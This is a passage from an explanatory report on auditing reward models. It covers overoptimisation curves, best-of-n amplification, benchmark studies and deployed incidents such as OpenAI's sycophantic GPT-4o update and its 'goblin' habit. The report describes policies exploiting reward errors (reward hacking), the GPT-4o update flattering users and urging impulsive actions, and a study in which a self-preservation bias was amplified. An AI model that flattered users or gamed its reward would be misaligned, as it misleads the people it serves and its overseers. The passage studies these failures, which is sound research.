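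People therefore need to confirm the findings, but this can take fairly few judgments because they only have to check the features that survive. Choosing the triple-spaced version in 2 of 20 pairs would be convincing enough. If they chose the edited version about 40% of the time, roughly 100 pairs would be needed for the 95% interval to exclude an even split.

### Scoring every one-word reply

In a June 2025 study, researchers searched exhaustively instead of relying on a language model's guesses. They gave ten open reward models the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in each model's vocabulary as a reply. A token is the unit of text that language models read and write, usually a word or part of one. Some of the vocabularies contain more than 200,000 tokens.

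The rankings differed even between two models from the same developer. One, built on Google's Gemma, gave high scores to emotional words such as "love" and "wonder" and its lowest scores mostly to slurs and words for violence. The other, built on Meta's Llama, ranked "freedom" above "love" and gave most of its lowest scores to fragments of computer code. Across the ten models, those that shared a base model tended to have more similar rankings, even after accounting for their positions on RewardBench. This suggests that a reward model inherits some preferences from the language model it is built on.

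The researchers used data from EloEverything as the human standard. Visitors to this website see two items taken from Wikipedia and choose which they rank higher, and the site converts these choices into ratings with the Elo system from chess. The data contain 1.8 million comparisons of about 7,500 items by 12,515 users. The researchers scored the same items with each reward model, after changing the prompt to allow answers of more than one word.

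The average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between the people and a reward model was 0.29, which means that, ignoring ties, they ordered just under 65% of pairs of items the same way. The average correlation between two reward models was 0.55, or agreement on about 78% of pairs.

| Item | Rank among people | Average rank among reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Universe | 1 | 320 |
| Gravity | 7 | 320 |
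| Technology | 47.5 | 633.5 |
| Electronics | 78 | 3,966 |
| Human sexual activity | 45 | 5,913 |
| Black people | about 203 | 6,591 |

The result for "Universe" is less dramatic than it looks, because rank 320 is still in the top 5% and whatever people rank first is almost bound to fall when the correlation is only 0.29. The last three rows are harder to dismiss. The researchers suggest that names of identity groups appear disproportionately often in the rejected responses of the training data, so reward models learn to penalise the names themselves.

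### Changing the question

Many tokens scored poorly as answers to both "What is the best thing ever?" and "What is the worst thing ever?", while noncommittal answers such as "depends" scored well on both. If a reward model simply ranked things from good to bad, answers that scored poorly on the first question should score well on the second. A search for the lowest-scoring two- and three-token replies also found "Jews" among them for both the "greatest" and "worst" versions of the question. A penalty for mentioning the group explains this pattern better than a low rating of the group does.

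When the prompt asked for the greatest or best thing, most models' scores were more sensitive to differences among positive words than among negative ones. When it asked for the worst thing, the scores were on average more sensitive to differences among negative words, though only five of the ten models clearly showed this.

Common words tended to score higher than rare ones. This tendency was significant in all ten models for the "best" prompt, eight for "greatest" and seven for "worst". But positive words are generally more common, and after the researchers controlled for sentiment, the tendency was significant in two, five and eight models respectively. The evidence that reward models overvalue common words is therefore much stronger for the "worst" prompt than for "best".

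One-word replies are a poor sample of what a reward model scores in practice. A word such as "sex" can be appropriate in one context and not in another, and a single token gives the reward model little context. Scoring every possible reply is also impractical for longer replies, since a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens allows 40 billion two-token replies. For these, the researchers used an algorithm that repeatedly swaps tokens to raise the score. It can find bad replies with high scores but isn't guaranteed to find the worst.

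The human standard has its own faults. EloEverything's users are volunteers and probably not representative of the public. They also see pictures, and they answer a slightly different question from the one in the prompt. Some items have thousands of comparisons, and others have only six.

### Overpaid and underpaid features

Wang and colleagues' search can find only inclusion errors, because it keeps features that the reward model scores highly and the judge scores poorly. If the reward model gave too little credit for admitting a mistake, the search would never report that exclusion error. An exhaustive ranking includes the lowest-ranked replies as well as the highest, so an auditor can look for exclusion errors among the lowest.

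A ranking has the same ambiguity as a preference pair. "Universe" may rank 320th because its own score is too low or because the scores of the 319 items above it are too high. Low scores across a whole group of related items make an exclusion error more plausible, and low scores under opposite prompts are even stronger evidence of one.

The automated search could also look for exclusion errors. Wang and colleagues note that their method can compare any two models, so an auditor could swap the roles and search for features that the judge favors and the reward model penalizes. People would still have to confirm that they value those features.

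## What happens when a system is trained on the audited reward model

An audit tests a reward model on responses collected beforehand. During training, the policy learns to write more of whatever the reward model scores highly. A scoring error that barely affects the audit's agreement rate can therefore affect a large share of the trained policy's output. Several research groups have tested how well audits predict this by training policies on audited reward models and comparing the results with the audit scores.

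### A rare error under selection

Suppose 1% of a policy's responses contain a stock phrase that people neither like nor dislike, and the reward model always ranks responses with the phrase above those without it. If we draw two random responses to a prompt, exactly one will contain the phrase 2 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 1.98% of the time. On those pairs, the reward model's rankings match people's preferences half the time, by chance. If they match on 75% of all other pairs, the overall agreement rate is 74.5%. The error lowers the rate by half a percentage point, which is too little for a test on 1,000 pairs to detect.

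Best-of-64 picks a response with the phrase whenever at least one of the 64 responses contains it, which happens 1 − 0.99^64 = 47% of the time.

The mirror case is a feature that people value and the reward model always ranks last. Best-of-n picks a response with this feature only if all n responses have it, so even a very common feature soon disappears:

| Responses drawn (n) | Picks with a neutral feature that 1% of responses have, always ranked first | Picks with a valued feature that 90% of responses have, always ranked last |
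|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 90% |
| 4 | 4% | 66% |
| 16 | 15% | 19% |
| 64 | 47% | 0.1% |
| 256 | 92% | practically none |

An audit would probably catch an error on a feature as common as the one in the last column. But if only 1% of responses had the valued feature, the error would lower the agreement rate by at most 1.5 points, and best-of-64 would almost never pick a response that had it.

Anyone who reads the best-of-64 outputs will notice a stock phrase that appears in half of them, but can't notice a valued feature that is missing from all of them. To find these exclusion errors, the auditor needs responses from other sources, such as the starting model, other language models or human writers, and has to check which good ones the reward model scores poorly.

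Reinforcement learning can amplify small errors too. The policy that maximises the penalised objective gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) × e^(r/β). If the rest of the score is unrelated to the phrase, a bonus of b for the phrase multiplies its odds by e^(b/β). With β = 0.1, a bonus of only 0.5 raises the odds from 1:99 to about 148:99, so the phrase goes from 1% of responses to about 60%. Actual training usually stops well short of this optimum.

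### Overoptimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements of how the true quality of responses changes as a policy optimises a reward model's score, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Using people to judge quality would have taken too many judgements, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. They then optimised a policy against a smaller model and tracked the gold score.

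They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) over the policy's responses. It is 0 for the starting model and grows as the policy moves away. For best-of-n it has a simple formula, log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 3.2 for best-of-64. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two curves fitted the gold score well:

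best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are constants fitted to the results, and this β is not the penalty strength from before. Both curves rise and then fall. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to the starting model's score at twice that distance. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, for example, the peak would be at d = 2, or about best-of-148, and drawing more responses than that would make the chosen ones worse. The reinforcement learning curve returns to the starting score at e (about 2.7) times its peak distance.

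Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then successfully predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models had smaller values of β, meaning their gold scores held up better. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger policy gained less from training than a smaller one, but its gold score peaked at about the same distance from the starting model. Penalizing that distance worked much like stopping training early and gave no better gold score at a given distance, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

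The shape of the curves also says something about random and systematic error. Suppose a reward model's score is the gold score X plus independent noise Z, and both follow normal distributions. Then each extra point of the reward model's score brings, on average,

Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

points of gold score. If the noise has a quarter of the variance of X, that comes to 0.8 points. Noise of this kind makes optimisation less rewarding but can't make the gold score fall. Since the gold score did fall, either the noise had a different distribution or the reward models had errors of another kind. Gao and colleagues suspect mainly the second. A reward model may learn, for instance, that longer answers are better, which holds in its training data but fails for the very long answers that the policy eventually writes.

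This suggests collecting new comparisons on the policy's current responses and retraining the reward model as training proceeds. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same total distance into k such rounds would add βd log k to the final gold score if α and β stayed the same in every round and the distances were additive, but they did not test this.

A gold model is a poor substitute for a person in some respects. It labels every pair consistently, while people contradict themselves and each other. It may also share errors with the reward models under test, since both are language models of the same type, and the experiment would count those errors as quality. Shared errors are plausible because reward models' rankings of one-word replies resembled each other more than they resembled people's. The main limitation Gao and colleagues name is that their experiment leaves out the difference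 between people's labels and what they intended. Raters sometimes choose a response that only appears to do what they want, and a policy can exploit this. The true quality of a policy trained on human labels could therefore peak earlier than their curves suggest.

Later work has mostly confirmed the rise and fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, which have no separate reward model to exploit. The paper used GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score. A correction for length did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

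Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, added the amount of preference data. They prove that, in a simplified setting where the true scores of responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the average gain over the starting policy is at most

σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The second term in the minimum has an intuitive explanation. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of those that suit the prompt, and the best of many normal draws improves very slowly as the number of draws grows. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises this limit by only 37%. Moving further from the starting model can't make up for a lack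 of data, so Aouad and colleagues recommend letting K grow roughly in line with the logarithm of M.

Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion. For the smallest reward model, curves in √(log M) and log M fit almost equally well, explaining 99.2% and 99.0% of the variation in the peak gold score. For the larger ones, √(log M) fit significantly better. Each increase in M also added new prompts, from two at the smallest M to 1,000 at the largest, so some of the benefit may come from more varied prompts. They tested best-of-n and a simulation of reinforcement learning that reweights a fixed pool of responses, but they did not train a policy. They leave tests with human preferences to future work.

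### Asking people to judge the trained policies

The most direct evidence comes from Frick and colleagues, who trained one policy on each of nine popular reward models with high benchmark scores and let the public vote on the policies. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model scored all of them. The top-scoring response became the "chosen" one, and a response at a random lower rank became the "rejected" one. The researchers then used DPO to train a separate copy of Llama on each reward model's pairs. The copies competed on Chatbot Arena for six days in September 2024, along with some models without this training, and collected 12,190 votes.

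The best of the nine policies reached an Arena score of 1216 and the worst 1172, with 95% intervals of about 10 points either way. On the usual Elo scale, people would choose the best over the worst about 56% of the time. Llama scored 1178 without the extra training, and four of the nine reward models produced no detectable improvement over that, even though all nine had done well on benchmarks.

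Frick and colleagues then checked which offline measures had predicted the votes. The best predictor was agreement with human choices on individual pairs. Accuracy on questions with checkable answers also predicted them, especially in mathematics, but less well. The paper reports an overall correlation of 0.77 between its evaluations and the votes. By contrast, a reward model's ability to rank 20 language models in the same order as people had almost no correlation with the votes, and scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with them.

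Frick and colleagues suggest that rankings of whole models are too coarse. The shortcut from the memorisation study, recognising popular models, offers a more specific explanation, because it doesn't help a reward model choose among 16 responses from the same model.

They also found that a reward model's scores in its weakest areas predicted the votes better than its average score. They converted its scores for six kinds of prompt, such as coding and mathematics, to a common scale and summarised them with different quantiles, from the lowest score to the highest. For almost every measure, lower quantiles correlated more strongly with the votes. The highest correlation for accuracy was 0.80.

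Frick and colleagues' explanation, that a policy can exploit a weakness in any area during training, is plausible. A reward model that agrees with people on 70% of pairs in each of five areas has the same average as one that agrees on 80% in four areas and 30% in the fifth, but the second would train the policy to do the opposite of what people want in the fifth area. However, the researchers did not check whether the policies got worse in the areas where their reward models were weak.

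The evidence for the weakest-area result is also limited. With nine policies, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95, and the interval for 0.80 is nearly the same. Frick and colleagues compared many measures on the same nine results, so the best ones probably did well partly by luck. It makes sense to report the weakest area alongside the average, but not yet to choose between two reward models on the weakest area alone.

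### Benchmark scores and reinforcement learning

Malik and colleagues tested whether RewardBench 2 scores predict how well reward models perform in two uses. One was best-of-16 sampling, in which they used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 responses to each question. The questions came from seven common tests on subjects including mathematics, coding and factual knowledge. Average benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with average test results, so the benchmark is a good guide for that use.

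For reinforcement learning, they trained a policy on each of 17 reward models with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm. Each policy started from an early version of AllenAI's Tulu 3 that averaged 54.1 on nine tests.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Policy's average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy, strong | 9 | 49.8 to 68.5 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| On-policy, weak | 3 | 6.1 to 41.4 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
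| Off-policy | 5 | 65.8 to 72.6 | 54.5 to 58.5 |

In "on-policy" training, the policy normally learns from responses it has just written, as in PPO. "Off-policy" training uses responses collected beforehand, as Frick and colleagues did with DPO. Malik and colleagues instead call a reward model on-policy if it comes from the same family of language models as the policy and was trained on the same mixture of prompts that PPO uses, and off-policy if either condition fails.

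Among the nine strong on-policy reward models, the benchmark score did not predict how well the trained policy performed. The correlation was −0.26, which is indistinguishable from zero with nine cases, and the best policy came from the reward model with the second-lowest score. Benchmark scores did distinguish the three bad reward models, which Malik and colleagues had deliberately made by reversing preference labels, and training on one of these made the policy far worse.

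The off-policy results are more surprising. The reward model with the highest benchmark score of all 17 also did best at best-of-16, but the policy trained on it with PPO reached only 54.5, barely above the starting point. This reward model was built on Llama 3.1 Instruct instead of Tulu. The two off-policy reward models built on Tulu but trained on other prompts did somewhat better, at 57.0 and 58.5. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a top reward model's training recipe to their own base model instead of downloading the reward model itself.

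This appears to conflict with the Arena experiment, where accuracy predicted the outcome. Differences in what the two benchmarks measure may explain part of the conflict but not all of it, because Malik and colleagues also report each reward model's accuracy on Frick and colleagues' human votes. Among the nine strong models, the correlation between that accuracy and the PPO results was only 0.12.

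The difference in training methods probably matters more. In the Arena experiment, each reward model picked the best of 16 responses from a fixed pool, and the policy learned from those picks. This closely resembles best-of-16, where Malik and colleagues also found that accuracy predicts performance. PPO keeps generating new responses as the policy changes, so the reward model has to score responses that are less and less like those in the audit.

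The studies also measured different outcomes. Frick and colleagues counted votes, while Malik and colleagues averaged test results and reported the best intermediate version of each policy over a variety of settings. If a policy improved and then worsened through overoptimisation, their figure would include only the peak. This is a reasonable way to choose a policy to release, but it hides one of the main expected differences between a good reward model and a mediocre one. Malik and colleagues' nine strong reward models were also similar to each other in base model and training data, whereas Frick and colleagues' nine came from several developers and ranged from 7 to 340 billion parameters.

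The two experiments may not conflict. Both suggest that a very low score, such as the 6.1 one model received, is a reliable warning, and that a developer can't use a leaderboard to pick the best reward model for reinforcement learning. An accuracy test on responses from the developer's own policy, repeated during training, should be more informative, though neither group tried it.

### Policies trained under perturbation

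Zang and colleagues' audit measures how much a reward model's confidence falls after edits such as typing errors and translation. To test whether the audit also predicts training results, they took five reward models with small falls and five with large ones. With each reward model, they used PPO to train one policy on ordinary chat data and another on data with the same kinds of edits. GPT-5 then compared the two policies' answers, with instructions to judge logic, accuracy and depth and to ignore style.

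The policy with the edited data won less often when the fall in the audit was larger, with a rank correlation of −0.88. This is a strong result for ten reward models, but choosing five from each end of the scale tends to make a correlation look stronger than it would be among typical models. The policies were also trained on the chat data that Zang and colleagues used for the audit, so we don't know whether the audit would predict results on new prompts.

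The comparison also measures relative quality, because each policy competed only against the other policy trained on the same reward model. If both were equally bad, they would split the wins evenly, and the reward model would look robust.

### Scores that barely vary

A policy can learn slowly even from an accurate reward model. According to Malik and colleagues, *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin and colleagues, 2025) found that the results of reinforcement learning depend on both the reward model's accuracy and how much its scores vary among the policy's responses to the same prompt.

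Two reward models with the same agreement rate can have different effects in training. Basic forms of reinforcement learning raise or lower the probability of each response in proportion to its score minus the average score for the prompt. Suppose one reward model scores three responses 3, 2 and 1, and another scores them 2.02, 2.00 and 1.98. Both rank the responses in the same order, so they have the same agreement rate, but the adjustments are proportional to +1, 0 and −1 with the first model and +0.02, 0 and −0.02 with the second.

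More training doesn't remove the difference, because training penalizes the policy for moving away from the starting model. With a penalty strength of 0.1, the ideal policy under the second reward model multiplies the starting model's odds of giving the best response rather than the worst by e^0.4, or about 1.5. Under the first reward model, it multiplies them by e^20, or almost 500 million.

If every score is too small by the same factor, the developer can easily fix this by multiplying the scores or weakening the penalty. Some training software also partly compensates automatically, which is why Gao and colleagues, who mostly trained without a penalty, expected the overall scale of the scores to make no difference. It's harder to fix a reward model that gives good and bad answers very different scores on mathematics but nearly the same scores on medical questions. The policy will then learn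 mostly from the mathematics, even if the reward model is equally accurate on both.

An auditor can check for this without human labels by drawing perhaps 16 responses per prompt from the policy and comparing the standard deviation of each prompt's scores across kinds of prompt. The result applies only to that policy, because the reward model may separate another policy's responses more clearly. A large spread isn't good in itself, since a reward model that strongly overvalues length would also produce one.

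### Biases that come from the policy's own responses

In all the cases so far, a bad outcome starts with a fault in the reward model. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) shows that training can amplify a bias even when the reward model has no preference for it.

Developers often collect preferences on the policy's own responses. Suppose the policy's better answers also tend to promote a brand. People choose these answers because they are better. A reward model trained on those choices can learn to reward the promotion too, much as it can learn to reward the jargon in expert answers.

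To test this, Hahm and colleagues built policies whose biased responses were better than their unbiased ones. In the main experiment, the bias was a tendency to mention AI. GPT-4.1 did most of the labelling, and a survey of people gave similar results. Only the chosen response had the bias in 36% of the pairs that people judged, compared with 1.3% where only the rejected response had it. The resulting reward model preferred the biased version in 77% of new pairs with otherwise similar content, which is an inclusion error.

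Training with PPO or DPO raised the share of biased responses from 19% to nearly 100%. Best-of-16 raised it from 20% to 60%. Response quality also rose, so a developer who tracked only quality would have judged the training a success. Nine other biases, including sexism, brand promotion and a concern for self-preservation, also became more common under best-of-n.

Hahm and colleagues then replaced the reward model with four public ones that had not been trained on the policy's responses. On pairs with similar content, all four gave a higher score to the version without the bias, so an auditor who used counterfactual pairs would have passed them. Yet best-of-n with these reward models still made the bias more common, because the best answers available were mostly biased.

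Counterfactual pairs measure the effect of a feature alone, but selection during training depends on whether responses with the feature score higher overall, whether because of the feature or something that accompanies it. To predict what training will amplify, an auditor should also compare the average scores of the policy's own responses with and without the feature, without controlling for quality. If that gap is large but the counterfactual effect is near zero, the reward model isn't at fault and changing it may not help, so the developer needs to get the policy to produce good responses without the feature.

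The increase in biased responses depended heavily on how strongly bias was linked to quality. When biased responses were only slightly better than unbiased ones, best-of-16 raised their share from 11% to 33%, but when they were no better, their share did not rise. Contaminated preference data could also increase bias in an ordinary policy that had no such link. In two tests with PPO, the share of biased responses rose from 10% to 21% and from 11% to 15%. Hahm and colleagues also mixed ordinary preference data with pairs in which the chosen response was biased and the rejected one was not. A 5% share of these pairs was enough for best-of-n to amplify the bias.

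With PPO, one of three reward model designs meant to resist misleading features let the bias reach 100%. The other two held it to 59% and 67%, but their policies improved much less, beating the original policy 64% and 70% of the time, compared with over 90% for the first. Collecting new preferences on the trained policy's responses and retraining the reward model suppressed most of the increase in bias by the fifth round, but quality again improved more slowly.

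Hahm and colleagues created the link between bias and quality on purpose, and they leave open whether it arises in ordinary training. Weak links of this kind seem likely to occur by accident, since language models have many tendencies and some will happen to be more common in their better answers. It is unknown how often such a tendency is both harmful and tied closely enough to quality to matter.

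## Reward errors found in deployed systems

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose the reward models and sometimes planted the errors themselves. Developers also find reward errors by accident, after the public has started using a system. OpenAI has published accounts of two such cases: an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, and a series of models that kept mentioning goblins.

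### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI had judged this behaviour unacceptable. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

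OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals at once, each with its own weight. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. It also changed the use of memory and included fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but the company's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

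Suppose, for example, that the main signal scores a flattering answer 0.5 points below a frank one, and the thumbs signal scores it 1 point above. If the thumbs signal has 30% of the weight, the flattering answer's total is lower by 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.05 points. At 40%, its total is higher by 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.1 points. An audit of the main signal alone would give the same reassuring result in both cases, so the auditor needs to test the weighted total that the policy is trained on.

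OpenAI didn't publish the actual weights or report retraining the model without the thumbs signal, so it's unclear how much of the flattery came from that signal. But a later Meta report, *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), gives reasons to distrust such ratings. Meta trained a model to predict when users of its chatbot characters would give a thumbs-up. Users often gave one at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries and flattery are common. When the chatbot asked a clarifying question, they often gave no rating and rated the final answer instead. A scorer trained on these ratings will tend to overvalue flattery (an inclusion error) and undervalue clarifying questions (an exclusion error).

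In a small study, the thumbs-up predictor mostly agreed with Meta's main preference model about which versions of the chatbot were better, so an overall comparison would not have exposed these problems. Nie and colleagues used the predictor only to help rank candidate responses for training data, and decided against using it directly as a reward in reinforcement learning. In a comment in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, called any use of thumbs-up data risky.

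### Why the release tests missed the flattery

OpenAI's tests on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good, including most tests of the model's behaviour. None of the tests required for release measured flattery, although OpenAI was researching related problems.

OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. The measures in such tests include thumbs ratings, choices between two replies, and patterns of use. If people approve of flattering replies more often, a reward based on approval teaches the model to flatter, and a test based on approval then counts the flattery as an improvement.

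The thumbs signal may have predicted users' ratings accurately, but it was wrong by the standard of OpenAI's Model Spec. This public document describes how OpenAI's models should behave and explicitly discourages sycophancy.

Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they had no measurements to weigh against the favourable results, and some were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. User feedback after the full release helped to reveal the flattery, which the earlier small test had not measured in enough detail.

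In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In the later post, it said it would change its release process by adding tests for sycophancy and letting concerns about a model's behaviour block a release, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B results were good. It also planned an early test for volunteers.

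In August 2025, OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) reported that the company had changed how it used feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness. The same post describes daily, weekly and monthly return visits as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. But people can return to a chatbot for other reasons, and *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* argues that choosing updates by A/B test implicitly optimises models for keeping users. A longer test would therefore still need a measure other than approval or use. (A later section covers experiments on how flattery affects people.)

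### Where the goblins came from

The second case began with complaints that GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI looked for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked to include them. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the release, and "gremlin" by 52%. The post doesn't give the starting rates, and OpenAI didn't find the new rates especially alarming.

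The words became even more common with GPT-5.4, mostly in conversations where the user had selected ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. Responses with this setting made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of goblin mentions. Goblin mentions were therefore about 78 times as frequent per response with the setting as without it ((66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5)).

That pattern didn't prove that the reward was at fault, because the Nerdy setting also gave the model written instructions to be playful, which could have produced more mentions of goblins without any reward for them. So OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, giving higher scores on average to the outputs with those words in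 76.2% of the datasets.

Comparing outputs for the same task was sensible because it removes differences in difficulty between tasks, as the per-prompt constant does in *SEAL*'s regression.

However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the words. An output that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways, and this reward was meant to favor playfulness. To separate the word's effect from that of the playfulness around it, OpenAI could have replaced "goblin" with an ordinary word and scored the output again. The measured difference still matters for what training amplifies, because a policy can pick up a word that merely accompanies high-scoring responses, as Hahm and colleagues found with other features.

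OpenAI doesn't say how many datasets it examined. The smallest number that can give 76.2% is 21, of which 16 would have higher scores for creature words. If higher and lower scores were equally likely in each dataset, at least 16 of 21 would have higher scores about 1.3% of the time. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation if the datasets were independent, although OpenAI examined more than one reward signal and reported the one that stood out.

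The post also doesn't give the size of the difference, so we can't tell how strong the incentive was. A dataset counts towards the 76.2% whether outputs with creature words scored 0.01 points higher or a full point higher. Even a small difference could matter, because selection during training can make a rare feature common.

OpenAI also did not report whether people liked the words. It concedes in its post that a single "little goblin" can be charming, and users who chose a nerdy personality may have enjoyed it. The annoyance comes from repetition, which a rater who sees one pair of responses can't detect. A reward model could match every such rater's preferences and still train a policy to repeat the same joke across conversations. An auditor could show raters a batch of responses from the same policy or, as in Meta's annotation process, ask them whether a response uses a phrase that recurs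 across responses or conversations.

### How the habit spread

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions. But as creature words became more common in training samples with those instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without them. If the rate had tripled from 3% to 9% with the instructions, for example, it might have risen from 0.04% to 0.12% without them. The same network produces both kinds of sample, so a habit learned in one setting can carry over to another.

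Reusing the model's outputs can spread the habit further. Developers often use a model's responses from reinforcement learning as examples in supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate them. If the rewarded responses mention goblins, the next model learns to mention goblins even without the Nerdy reward, and its own outputs may become examples for later training. OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, along with other overused creatures such as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. OpenAI doesn't estimate how much of the spread came from reused outputs and how much happened directly during reinforcement learning.

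In March 2026, OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality. It also removed the reward signal that favoured creature words and filtered out training examples that contained them. The filter needs some care, because a model should still be able to discuss animals, and most uses of "frog" turned out to be legitimate.

GPT-5.5 started training before OpenAI found the cause. It never had a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. For Codex, OpenAI added an instruction not to talk about goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they are clearly relevant to the user's request. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes it in full. The instruction hides the habit without removing it from the network, and OpenAI's post includes a command for deleting the instruction.

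GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins less after March, but OpenAI attributes this to withdrawing the Nerdy personality, so the drop isn't evidence that the changes to the reward and the data worked. A better test would compare a model trained after those changes with one trained before them, which OpenAI's post doesn't do.

### What other developers disclose

Developers have published few direct comparisons between their production reward models and human judgements. Nie and colleagues give perhaps the most detailed account. Meta's chatbot characters run on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, and are trained to make people use them more. Annotators chose the more engaging of two replies, either after reading a finished conversation or while chatting with the character themselves. Meta repeatedly added new batches of these choices to the training data and retrained its preference model. The table shows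 the preference model's agreement with annotators on each new batch, before and after the model was trained on it.

| Batch | Finished conversations, before | Finished conversations, after | Live chats, before | Live chats, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 57.2% | 72.1% | 50.3% | 64.4% |
| November 2024 | 55.7% | 72.5% | 51.0% | 62.8% |
| December 2024 | 61.9% | 74.2% | 54.6% | 66.9% |

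The "before" columns better indicate how a reward model will handle new material. On live chats, the existing model did little better than guessing each time. Meta kept its annotation guidelines largely the same, so changes in the chatbot and its conversations probably explain much of the drop. An agreement rate measured a few weeks earlier would have been badly out of date.

The report also shows how noisy labels can hide an improvement. Three annotators judged each pair in a separate sample. When the test used one annotator's label per pair, further training on the sample raised the preference model's agreement rate from 59.0% to at most 60.2%. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, the rate rose from 66.8% to about 71%. The unanimous pairs are probably easier than average, so 71% overstates how well the model would do on all pairs.

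Version 12 of the chatbot was a clear case of overoptimisation. On prompts from user traffic, the reward model preferred Version 12's replies to the previous version's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50% to 65%. On internal prompts, the figure was only 43.7%. In a seven-day A/B test, the number of users hardly changed, and use per active user fell by 2.9%. Meta then set a limit of 65% on how often the reward model should prefer a new version. Later versions raised use again, but one failure is little evidence for that exact limit.

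Nie and colleagues also found that the preference model favoured English replies to Hindi prompts. To correct this, they added preference pairs and new training examples for the chatbot itself. On a difficult test set, replies in the wrong language fell from 75% to 1.5%, though the report doesn't separate the effects of the two changes. In one experiment, the average number of emojis per reply rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during training, even though they removed every emoji before scoring the replies. They attribute the rise to the policy copying the style of earlier turns in the conversation.

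*MiniMax-M1* (2025), a report on an open model from the Chinese company MiniMax, describes testing a judge against several annotators' blind preferences, but its account of the test gives no agreement rate. For questions with known answers, MiniMax also had the judge pick the best of several responses, and compared how often it picked a correct one with how often at least one was correct. The judge still favoured long responses, and correcting this bias before training often failed to stop the policy from exploiting it. MiniMax therefore monitored response length during training and adjusted the judge whenever responses grew longer without getting better.

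*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a helpfulness reward model trained on another language model's judgements instead of people's. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair of responses four times, with their order randomised, and the developers kept 66,000 pairs with a clear difference. They used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of reinforcement learning, because longer use could lead the policy to exploit the reward model. Agreement with DeepSeek-V3 would not show whether the reward model agreed with people.

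Many published safety tests examine the finished model rather than the reward model. For example, Anthropic's (2026) system card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists investigations of reward hacking, in which a model finds unintended ways to score well. Such tests can detect the result of a reward error, but they don't measure how often a particular reward model disagrees with people.

The published cases show that reward errors can go undetected in a developer's tests and reach the public. These cases can't be used to estimate how common such errors are, because developers decide which ones to investigate and publish, and users have to notice most of them first, which is harder with exclusion errors. To make that estimate, outsiders would need audit results for all of a developer's reward signals, including the ones that caused no trouble.

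## Disagreement among the people whose choices are used

The people who supply held-out labels often choose differently between the same two responses, and one person may choose differently on two occasions. An auditor can average out some of this disagreement. The rest reflects real differences between people, so the auditor has to decide whose choices the reward model should match.

### Why raters disagree

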